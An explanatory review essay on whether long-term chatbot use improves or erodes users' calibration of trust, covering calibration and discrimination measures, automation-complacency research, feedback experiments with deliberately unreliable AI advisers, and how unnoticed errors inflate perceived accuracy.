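# Does experience with chatbots improve or erode users' sense of when to trust them?

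## What it means for trust to match accuracy, and how change is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many of their answers are right, but some are wrong, and the wrong ones often read as smoothly as the rest. Researchers call a false but plausible answer a hallucination. Users therefore must keep deciding which answers to accept and which to check.

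People who have used a chatbot for months have decided hundreds of times whether to trust its answers, and there are two opposed expectations about how this affects their judgment. One is that users remember the errors they catch, such as an invented court case, and over time learn the error boundary, the line between tasks the model handles correctly and tasks on which it fails. The other is that good answers lead users to stop checking. After nineteen of them, it seems reasonable to skip the check on the twentieth, and a user who no longer checks will miss the errors that might have prompted more checking.

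In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland. One respondent still trusted ChatGPT at 90 to 95%, "as I usually get very good answers". Another had once believed "almost naively" that it would probably answer everything correctly, but had gradually come to trust it less. About half said that hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, while 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. The study recorded trust but not how often the answers each person received were right, so it can't show who had become a better judge of when to trust a chatbot. Someone whose trust fell may have trusted too much before, or may now trust too little.

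### Calibration, bias and discrimination

Suppose a user states, for each answer, the probability that it is correct. Calibration is the match between how likely the user thinks an answer to be right and how often such answers are right. If 80% of the answers to which someone gives an 80% chance turn out correct, that person is well calibrated at that level. Bias is a coarser figure, average trust minus average accuracy. Write p for the stated probability of each answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over n answers,

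bias = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n − (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

A positive bias means the user trusts too much, and a negative bias means too little. Discrimination is how well trust separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average level of trust. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the user rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for a user who guesses and 1 for a user who separates right from wrong answers perfectly.

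For example, a chatbot might give ten answers, eight of them right. The user is 90% confident in five of the answers and 70% confident in the other five, and each group contains one error. The user's average confidence is 80%, which matches the chatbot's accuracy, but the user is no more confident in the right answers than in the wrong ones.

| Stated probability | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
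|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 70% | 4 | 1 | 80% |

Average trust and accuracy are both 80%, so the bias is zero. But average trust is also 80% for the right answers and the wrong answers taken separately. Of the sixteen ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer has the higher trust in four and the lower in four, and the other eight are ties, so the AUC is 0.5. If the user checks only the five less trusted answers, they catch one of the two errors, about as many as they would by checking five at random. Calibration is also slightly off, because trust is ten points too high in the more trusted group and ten points too low in the less trusted one, and these differences cancel in the average. Giving every answer 80% trust would fix the calibration but wouldn't help the user find the errors.

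A second user might give the eight right answers 60% trust each and the two wrong ones 20%. Average trust is then 52%, so the bias is −28 points and this user badly underrates the chatbot. But checking just the two least trusted answers would catch both errors, so for everyday use the second user is arguably better off than the first.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) took similar measurements in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants each read answers to forty questions, with explanations, from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and gave the probability that each answer was right. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly rated the models as more accurate than they were. Their discrimination was barely above chance, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more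 confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are now old and most participants had no expertise in the questions, so the figures are only of historical interest, but the method still applies. To compute calibration error, the researchers grouped answers by stated probability and averaged the size of the gaps between stated probability and actual accuracy, ignoring their direction, so the first user above would score ten points despite having a bias of zero.

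Even when confidence is well calibrated, weak discrimination between right and wrong answers means that avoiding errors requires discarding many valid answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) shows this for models' own confidence signals. In a simulation with an AUC of 0.71, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% by discarding low-confidence answers also removed 52% of the valid ones. People who sort answers by gut feeling face the same kind of tradeoff, and the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study discriminated less well than the simulated signal.

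### Trust, reliance and verification

The probabilities in these examples are beliefs, which are distinct from what people do with an answer. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much of the chatbot research draws on, treats trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that a machine or another person will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the output, acting on it or delegating a task. People can trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system but leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Verification is any step a user takes to find out whether an output is correct, such as searching the web or running the code.

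Researchers have not always distinguished between trusting an AI and acting on its output. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) criticise their own field for equating trust with the likelihood that a programmer accepts generated content. A programmer may accept a suggestion to test it, or because rewriting it is quicker than starting from scratch. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes an experiment in which measures of how often people went along with an AI gave different results from the same people's trust ratings.

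Users' trust in a chatbot's answers may also be unrelated to whether they check them. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, two thirds of them daily chatbot users, and found a correlation of .01 between trusting the answers and double-checking them before acting. About 67% said that they double-check, while 37% said that they generally trust the answers. But the survey used only one question to measure each, and when Pyae removed five people who had ticked the same box throughout, the correlation became −.12, with a margin of error from −.28 to just above zero. Users who trust the answers more may well check them somewhat less, and other surveys point that way. According to the review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers in 2025 and found that greater confidence in generative AI was associated with less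 self-reported critical thinking.

If months of use make people more trusting and less inclined to check, their judgement has not necessarily got worse. Someone whose trust in a chatbot that is right 90% of the time rises from 50% to 85% has moved from a bias of −40 points to one of −5. Checking less can also be an improvement. The user in the first example who makes five checks and catches one error would do better to learn where errors tend to occur, make two checks and catch both errors. Whether behaviour is good depends on which answers people accept and whether those answers are right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures this only in cases where a person first disagreed with the AI. It defines over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers to which the person switched, and under-reliance as the share of the AI's right answers to which the person did not switch.

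Questionnaire scores alone cannot show whether trust matches accuracy. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) sensibly argue that the aim should be appropriate trust, not the highest possible trust, and they treat "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign. But they derived their score ranges by matching people's scores with the same people's descriptions of their own trust, after a short video about facial recognition. They did not factor in how well the technology worked, so the ranges cannot show whether a given score is too high.

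### What research on automation found before chatbots

Psychologists and engineers studied the same problem in cockpits and control rooms decades earlier. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied it with operators running a simulated pasteurization plant. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments in which trust followed the machine's recent performance with a lag, falling over several trials after a fault rather than all at once. Trust, the operators' confidence in their own manual control, and their individual leanings together accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much they used the automatic controllers. Operators also monitored controllers more often when they distrusted them. These findings are encouraging for the view that people learn from practice when to trust a system, but a fault in a plant affects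 how it runs, while a chatbot user may never discover that a date in an answer is wrong.

Lee and See later added two distinctions to calibration. Resolution, which is close to discrimination, is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is high, a large change in what the machine can do produces a large change in trust. Specificity is whether a person trusts particular functions at particular times or the system as a whole. A user with high specificity might accept a chatbot's grammar corrections but doubt its citations. A user with low specificity has a single opinion about "the AI", which at best is likely to be right only on average.

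Research on automation complacency, the reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually worked, supports the more pessimistic expectation. Lee and See describe how, after a navigation system malfunctioned, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. It arises when people have several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the machine for their attention. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to miss problems that an aid fails to flag and to follow its wrong advice.

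How far this applies to chatbots is uncertain. Someone reading a single answer closely isn't dividing their attention like a pilot watching six instruments, though someone skimming an AI summary between meetings may be. Complacency also depends on more than how trusting a person is. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53% of its failures and low scorers caught only 19%.

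### What each kind of study can show

To find out whether experience improves judgement, researchers have to observe how users change over time, but much of the evidence comes from one-time surveys that compare frequent with infrequent users. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed 115 students and found that those who used ChatGPT more often trusted it more. Use may have raised their trust, but it is just as possible that trusting students use it more, or that some courses set tasks it does well. Such surveys are also prone to survivorship bias, because they miss dissatisfied users who have quit. Suppose half of 100 new users start with 80% trust and half with 40%. If the less trusting half quit within six months, average trust among users rises from 60% to 80% even though nobody has changed their mind.

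Self-reports of checking need particular caution. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% said they always verify what the chatbot tells them, 51% said they verify selectively, and 11% said they never do. But some of those who said they always verify also admitted accepting its summaries uncritically.

Pollsters who ask a new sample the same questions every year can show whether users as a whole have become more or less trusting. But because both the people and the chatbots change between rounds, these surveys can't show how individual users learn from experience.

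A longitudinal study measures the same people more than once, so it can show who changed and in which direction. In *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) used qualitative surveys to follow 27 users of My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, for four weeks. A sample this small can show what people think about as their trust forms, but it can hardly establish how common a pattern is. Larger longitudinal studies still lose participants, and the company may replace the model halfway through. The questions can also affect trust. Two of Ryser and colleagues' respondents said their trust had dropped when they saw the sample hallucination in the questionnaire, and someone who answers questions about errors every month may start to look for them.

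Usage logs avoid some of this because they record what people did rather than what they remember doing. Researchers can use them to compare users by tenure (how long or for how many sessions someone has used the product) and to follow one account over time. But logs usually don't record what the user believed about an answer, whether they checked it in another browser tab, or whether it was right. A user who stops asking follow-up questions may have become careless or may have learned to write a better first request.

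Experiments can supply the missing measure of accuracy because the researchers know which answers are correct, and random assignment lets them attribute a difference to the experience they provided. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI's guess about coloured dots was right, using only the confidence it displayed. After each judgement, participants learned whether they had been correct. Over fifty rounds their accuracy rose from 62% to 86% with an ordinary AI and from 55% to 87% with an overconfident one, and both calibration and discrimination improved. When high confidence signalled a wrong answer, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. People can learn from this kind of experience, but the session took only about nine minutes, and every trial included ground-truth feedback, meaning information from outside the chatbot that shows whether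 its answer was right, which hardly anyone gets so consistently in everyday use.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports another experiment, in which exposure had a different effect. People who had used AI on the first tasks chose it more often for later easy tasks than a control group did, while people who had done the first tasks alone did not choose it less often than the control group. Participants were judging whether AI would save time, not whether its answers were correct, and this experiment also took place within a single session.

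Combining the strengths of these designs is hard. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) argues that researchers measure trust properly only if they vary how trustworthy the system is and check whether users' trust changes with it. This is seldom possible in the field. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed attempts to improve calibration and found that the way researchers had measured it often limited what they could conclude. An ideal study would ask the same people every month how likely particular answers are to be right, log which answers they check, score the answers independently and record every change of model. Few studies measure even trust, checking and accuracy together over months.

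## What users can learn from their own use when errors often go unnoticed

Li and Steyvers' participants learned quickly when to trust an AI because they found out after every judgement whether they had been right. Chatbot users seldom get that feedback. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together usually doesn't know the answer, and a wrong reply looks much like a right one. If they accept a wrong reply and nothing bad happens, they will probably remember it as another good answer. Months of this could make a person more trusting without teaching them anything about where the chatbot fails.

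### Five conversations with an unreliable adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments to test whether people can work out how reliable a chatbot is when nobody shows them the correct answers. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers chose questions that people often get wrong. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. It falls, but only 19% of a pilot group got this right.

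Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window, for up to five minutes per question. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers instructed it to argue for whichever answer they had picked. Over the first four conversations it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's original answer. To measure what participants had learned from the first four conversations, the researchers recorded how many switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth.

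In the first experiment, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and in the second they never saw it. Both ended with a question the participant had felt very unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not. It ended with a question they had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, so the adviser always argued for a false answer. The table gives the share of participants who switched.

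| Experiment | Last question | Saw correct answers | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Participant sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |

When people got feedback, they followed an adviser with a perfect record far more often than one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded more people than the one that had always been right (48% against 38%), but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

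The adviser's last answer was wrong, which makes the 67% less encouraging. These participants had correctly learned that the adviser had been right four times out of four, and then two thirds of them gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Feedback had taught them about the adviser's average accuracy but had not helped them tell its right answers from its wrong ones, since four right answers in a row contain no information about where a model goes wrong.

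Feedback also did not fully protect people from a bad adviser. In the first experiment, 61% of participants switched to an adviser's answer after they had just seen it fail four times. The researchers estimated that people this unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance, so the adviser still had some influence. The same participants rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so they relied on it more than their stated trust would suggest.

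The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and all participants saw the correct answers. When the adviser disagreed with the participant in the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of participants and human advisers persuaded 50%. GPT-5 persuaded 90% after four correct answers, which is not significantly more than in the first conversation, and 55% after a mixed record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these systems and lose it rather than gain it.

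That is a fair summary, but confirmed successes may well build some reliance. Reliance started at 83%, which left little room for it to rise. In an analysis that was not preregistered, comparing conversations with the same mix of true and false claims, a perfect record raised reliance on GPT-5 from 74% to 90%. In the third experiment, 67% of participants followed a good adviser if they had seen its answers confirmed, against 38% if they had not, although none of the preregistered tests made that comparison directly. There was no consistent sign that unconfirmed use built reliance over five conversations.

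In the third experiment, participants who got no feedback still seemed to notice some of the adviser's errors. In the early conversations, the adviser persuaded 81% of the people it disagreed with when it argued for true answers, but only 48% when it argued for false ones. Yet those who had resisted the bad adviser's false claims relied on it at the end as much as others relied on the good one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If that is right, a chatbot user can reject a bad answer and still trust the chatbot just as much in the next conversation.

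The experiments have limits. Participants had only five conversations, all in one session, and in the first experiment each lasted little more than a minute. Users could learn other things over a year and hundreds of conversations. The model was instructed to mislead, and unintended errors might be easier or harder to notice. Participants earned nothing for being right. The only participants who got no feedback were undergraduates at one American university. Feedback was either complete and authoritative or absent, whereas most people get something in between.

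### What users can learn from agreement

Earlier work gives one reason to think everyday users may learn when to trust a chatbot even if they often miss its errors. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) had 46 people judge which of two boxes contained more dots after seeing them for about a sixth of a second. Participants gave an answer, heard the opinion of one of four recorded advisers, and could then revise. Only half of them found out whether their final answer was right, but both groups came to favour the more accurate advisers.

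People without feedback can do this because agreement carries information. Suppose there are two possible answers, the user is right with probability a, the adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

rate of agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a user is right 70% of the time, an adviser who is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 66% of questions, and an adviser who is right 60% of the time will agree with them on 54%. A user who judges accuracy by agreement will therefore underrate both advisers but rank them correctly. Pescetelli and Yeung argue that people do somewhat better by giving more weight to agreement when they feel sure of their own answer.

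The method stops working when the user knows nothing. If a is 0.5, the rate of agreement is 50% for every adviser. Jones and colleagues deliberately created this situation in the first four conversations of their early experiments, where students were wrong on half the questions and the adviser agreed with them on half, regardless of its record. The students therefore couldn't have learned from agreement. An accountant who asks a chatbot about tax has a much better chance, because they already know many of the answers. When the same accountant asks about a rash, they can learn no more from agreement than the students could.

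Agreement can also mislead. If a chatbot repeats a popular myth that the user already believes, each will seem to confirm the other. Pescetelli and Yeung found that trust was distorted in predictable ways when advisers' errors coincided with participants' own. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who have no information about a model's performance judge it partly by whether it agrees with them where they feel confident. But confidence is an unreliable guide. In a study by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. That share is unusually high because the questions were chosen to trip people up, but people also ask chatbots the kinds of questions on which their intuitions are poor.

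### Trust after errors that people do see

Visible errors strongly affect users' trust. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a 60-round betting game. In each round, participants saw a question, an AI's answer and the AI's stated confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their decision, and then found out whether they were correct. The AI was simulated, and the questions had fictional premises so that nobody could look up the answers. The AI was normally right 70% of the time and usually more confident when it was right.

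After the tenth round, the researchers had the AI give one group five wrong answers with high confidence. It then went back to normal for the remaining 45 rounds. This group bet five cents on average and judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with seven cents and 89% in a control group that never saw the confident errors. Five correct answers given with low confidence did less damage.

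People slowly got better again at telling good answers from bad, but their trust took longer to recover. In a follow-up, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors from none to nine. People who had seen nine judged 72% of answers correctly up to the fortieth round and 84% after it. Their average bet hardly moved, from 5.6 to 5.8 cents, while the control group was betting 6.8. The researchers treat the lost earnings as a cost of damaged trust, which is true in hindsight because the AI had gone back to normal. But participants could not have known that, and some caution after a run of confident errors seems reasonable.

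Trust also fell, but for less obvious reasons, in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI) by Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026). The researchers showed 418 British adults 15 predictions from an AI system that looks for melanoma in images of skin lesions. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the image regions that had influenced it. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and estimated its accuracy. Only the researchers knew the true diagnoses.

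Trust ratings fell over the 15 cases, but the order of the cases no longer had a significant effect once the researchers accounted for which of five introductions to the system each participant had read. They also found no evidence that calibration improved with experience. However, their models of how calibration changed from case to case didn't give reliable estimates, so some participants may still have learned something.

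Ventura and colleagues put more weight on another result. The set of 15 cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust ratings were calibrated, while the introductions added about 3%. The researchers infer that hands-on experience matters most, but this goes too far. They measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the system's accuracy, and they calculated most of the accuracy figures from the cases that person saw. If the system's accuracy differed between sets, the distances would differ too, even if everyone gave identical ratings. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

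These studies' results differ mainly because of who saw the correct answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues' participants saw it every time, as did most of Jones and colleagues', and both groups changed their behaviour to fit the system's record. The participants who never saw it did not reliably improve in either study. Ventura and colleagues' participants could respond only to what was on the screen, such as a high melanoma score next to a low reliability score. A fall in their trust may have been a reaction to confusing displays, or may have had no particular cause.

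Other differences probably matter too. The five errors in Dhuliawala and colleagues' study came in a row, with high confidence attached, and cost participants money, so they were hard to miss. A chatbot's errors are usually scattered among good answers. Jones and colleagues' adviser could also argue back, which the other two systems could not. In their third experiment, some participants got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. After feedback, 6% of them followed an adviser that had always been wrong, compared with 21% of those who had talked to it. A fluent explanation may keep people listening to a source they have good reason to ignore.

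### Counting unnoticed errors as successes

A short calculation shows how far a user's impression can drift from the truth. Let p be the chatbot's true accuracy and d the share of its errors that the user notices. Out of every 100 answers, 100(1 − p) are wrong, and the user notices 100(1 − p)d of them. If the user counts everything else as a success, then

perceived accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)d

If a chatbot is right 85% of the time and a user notices 40% of its errors, the user will notice six of the 15 errors in 100 answers, and the chatbot will seem to be right 94% of the time. A user who trusts it that much overestimates its accuracy by nine percentage points. More generally, the overestimate is the share of answers that are wrong and go unnoticed, or (1 − p)(1 − d), where p is the chatbot's accuracy and d is the share of its errors that the user notices.

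If the user is impressed by the 94% and checks less often, d might fall to 0.16, and perceived accuracy would then rise to 97.6%. Surveys do link confidence in AI with less checking. The chatbot hasn't improved, but to the user it seems to make less than half as many mistakes as before, which gives them even less reason to check.

More use doesn't correct the mistake, but it does make the user surer of it. If a user sees a 94% success rate, the margin of error is about five points either way after 100 answers and about one and a half points after 1,000. The true rate of 85% lies outside both ranges.

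Two studies make a d of 0.4 plausible, but their rates come from particular experiments and old systems. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 people one AI moral judgement each, with its step-by-step reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. When the researchers had removed an important step, 39% of readers said there was an error. Readers did better with contradictions (69%) and invented details (66%), which give them something specific to object to. In *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023), people who saw a question-answering system's predictions without background information agreed with more than 60% of the wrong ones, so they rejected fewer than 40%.

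Park and colleagues' results also support the assumption that people treat a missed error as a success. Readers who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7 on average, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning, while those who spotted one gave 1.99. The researchers didn't control who spotted the errors, so some of this gap may exist because distrustful people look harder.

The formula leaves out false alarms, where a user takes a right answer for a wrong one. In Park and colleagues' experiment, 15.5% of readers reported an error in sound reasoning. At that rate, the user in the example would reject about 13 right answers and six wrong ones in every 100, and would put the chatbot's accuracy at 81%, slightly too low. More than two thirds of their objections would be mistaken. If the user wrongly rejected between 10% and 11% of right answers, the false alarms would offset the missed errors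 and the estimate would be correct. People probably reject far fewer right answers than that in ordinary use, when nobody is asking them to look for errors, but a suspicious user could end up with too little trust.

People may also do more than count the errors they notice. In experiments on learning from selective feedback, *Constructivist Coding* found that participants reconstructed their experience from their general knowledge of the task instead of just recording the outcomes they saw, and that the biased sample did not make them perform worse. A chatbot user with a sound general idea of how often these systems fail could likewise allow for the errors they miss. To do this properly, they would have to divide the error rate they see by the share of errors they notice. Someone who sees 6% errors and knows that they notice 40% of errors can work out that the true rate is 15%. But hardly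 anyone knows what share of errors they miss, and Jones and colleagues' results suggest that most people start out expecting too few errors.

### How many checks it takes to find a rare error

Thorough checking removes the problem of unnoticed errors, but rare errors still take a long time to find. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of a certain kind of question wrong, and the user checks every answer so carefully that no error escapes. If errors occur independently, the chance that n answers in a row are all right is 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, this has to fall to 5% or below:

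0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

If a chatbot gets 2% of its answers wrong, a user needs to check 149 answers fully to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. After twenty checks, about two thirds of users would still have found no errors. At an error rate of 15%, nineteen checks are enough. A user who notices only 40% of errors would need 373 answers to have the same chance at the 2% rate.

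A user also learns little from one error about which topics a chatbot gets wrong. To learn that it handles contract law well and tax law badly, a user needs to check enough answers in each. Errors tend to cluster, and if they all concern one narrow topic, a user who often asks about it will encounter them sooner than the calculation implies, while one who rarely asks about it could go years without seeing any.

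What users learn also depends on which answers they check. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 15 of them wrong, and a user checks the 20 that look most doubtful and finds eight errors. That catches more errors than checking 20 at random, which would find three on average, but it gives a poor estimate of the chatbot's accuracy. Only 60% of the checked answers were right, while assuming that the other 80 were all right gives an estimate of 92%. A random sample would give the true figure of 85% on average, but the user would have to check many answers that look fine, and few people would do that for long.

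### Tasks that reveal errors quickly and tasks that don't

How many errors a user notices depends on the task. When a program written by a chatbot fails to run, the computer produces an error message within seconds. The user gets this message without having to check the code, and it usually points to the faulty line. It also doesn't depend on the chatbot's assessment of its own work. Programmers get this kind of ground-truth feedback many times a day, and it resembles the feedback Li and Steyvers' participants received. But code that adds up the wrong column can still run without an error message, and the mistake may go unnoticed until someone compares the result with another source.

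Users rarely get this kind of feedback from summaries. To find a mistake in a summary, they have to read the document it was meant to save them from reading. Omissions are especially hard to spot. Park and colleagues found that readers noticed omissions less than any other type of error, and that omissions were the most common error in the reasoning of the six AI models they examined. Putting source text next to an answer helps somewhat. In *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, background information made people less likely to accept wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. But when they did misjudge an answer, they were more confident in their mistake than people who had seen no background.

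Advice about health, money or law has consequences, but they are slow to appear and hard to interpret. Jones and colleagues mention financial, dietary and career advice as cases where the outcome comes late, and job applications and business decisions as cases where too many other things affect it. A cold clears up whether or not the suggested remedy did anything. Sound advice about back pain may fail, and the patient may then blame the chatbot. A badly worded clause in a will causes no trouble until the person who made the will has died. Questions about history, politics or why a friend has stopped calling may never get a definite answer.

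These differences can mislead users about which tasks a chatbot does well. The example below uses invented figures to apply the formula to one person who uses the same chatbot for three tasks.

| Task | True accuracy | Share of errors noticed | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 85% | 90% | 86.5% |
| Summarising reports | 85% | 40% | 94% |
| Health questions | 80% | 10% | 98% |

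This person would trust the chatbot most on health, where it is least accurate, and their trust would be 18 points too high. They would trust it least on code, although it is as accurate there as on any other task, and that trust would be close to its actual accuracy. If they used their own experience to decide what to check, they would spend the most effort on code, where errors become apparent anyway.

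Users can sometimes get faster feedback by changing how they work. A programmer can write a test before asking for the code, so that a wrong result shows up at once. A student can work through a problem before looking at the chatbot's solution, so that a matching answer is some evidence that the chatbot is right. A tenant asking whether a landlord may keep the deposit has fewer ways to check the answer. They can pay a lawyer, which they hoped to avoid, or look up the statute if they know which one applies.

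## How users judge tasks they have not yet tried

Checking a chatbot's answers teaches users only about the tasks they check. When they bring it a new task, they have to guess from how it did on earlier ones. Someone who has watched it solve a differential equation will probably trust it to add up a restaurant bill. That guess would nearly always be right about a person, because hardly anyone learns differential equations before addition. Chatbots don't learn skills in the order people do, and they can fail at tasks that look much simpler than ones they have just done. Researchers call this unevenness jagged intelligence, and it makes success on one task an unreliable guide to the next.

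### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people use a language model's result on one question to predict its result on another. Each respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then saw whether a model had answered a different question correctly, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 sets of test tasks that ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

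In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people didn't change their estimates, which makes sense, since a right answer about a TV sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. To find pairs that did change people's minds, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the responses and used it to choose most of the later pairs. On a final set of 492 pairs, it predicted which would change people's minds with an AUC of 0.81. A simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right reached 0.60. People therefore generalise in fairly regular ways that depend on what the questions are about.

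Wrong answers changed people's beliefs more often than right answers did. For random pairs of questions, a BERT model predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, and the survey responses show the same pattern. This asymmetry ought to protect users, but it can't help when they don't notice an error.

A small follow-up compared guesses about AI with guesses about people. Respondents knew that some answers came from people and some from AI, but not which. Their estimates matched later performance better when the answers came from people. A different attitude to AI can't explain this, because respondents didn't know whose answers they were judging. The same way of generalising predicted people's performance better than AI's, at least in the two subjects tested, school chemistry and logical deduction.

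### Why a more capable model can mislead more

Vafa and colleagues show with an example that a better model can lead to worse results. One model can do only arithmetic, while a second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model succeed at both may trust it with all mathematics. If that user splits their questions evenly between the three topics, a third of the answers will be wrong. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic gets no wrong answers, but also no help with calculus.

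To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them by how well people's estimates matched the models' answers. Let b be the estimated chance that an answer is right, and let y be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

score = average of [yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)] / average of [y + α(1 − y)]

The weight α sets how much wrong answers matter compared with right ones. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. Higher scores are better.

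| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes matter most. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the score at the 99% threshold depends almost entirely on people's average doubt about the wrong answers. People thought wrong answers from either Alpaca or GPT-4 had a little over a 60% chance of being right, with only a point or two between the models. Dividing by the weighted number of answers also means that making fewer errors barely improves a model's score at this threshold. A cautious user might therefore still have accepted fewer wrong answers from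 GPT-4. The estimates of b also came from BERT, not directly from people choosing when to use each model.

### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people generalise from someone's performance in a field by assuming that it reflects a single underlying ability and that tasks have a single ranking from easy to hard. Under these assumptions, success is more informative about ability when the problem is hard, and failure is more informative when it is easy. Suppose a strong student solves 99% of easy problems and 80% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 90% and 20%. The strong student is four times as likely as the weak one to solve a hard problem, but only 1.1 times as likely to solve an easy one. The weak student is ten times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem, but only four times as likely to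 fail a hard one.

This works well for students. It goes wrong when people assume that an AI finds the same things hard as they do, which Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection. They write it as

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

where λ is 0 for someone who doesn't project at all and 1 for someone who ranks tasks for an AI exactly as they would for a person.

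The researchers tested the idea with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, measuring each problem's human difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT (the August 2023 version of GPT-3.5) got 82% of the problems right, and its accuracy was unrelated to human difficulty. The 911 people who predicted its results gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, so they trusted it too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Their estimates fell by about three points for every ten points of human difficulty, about half as steeply as another group's predictions of how people would do.

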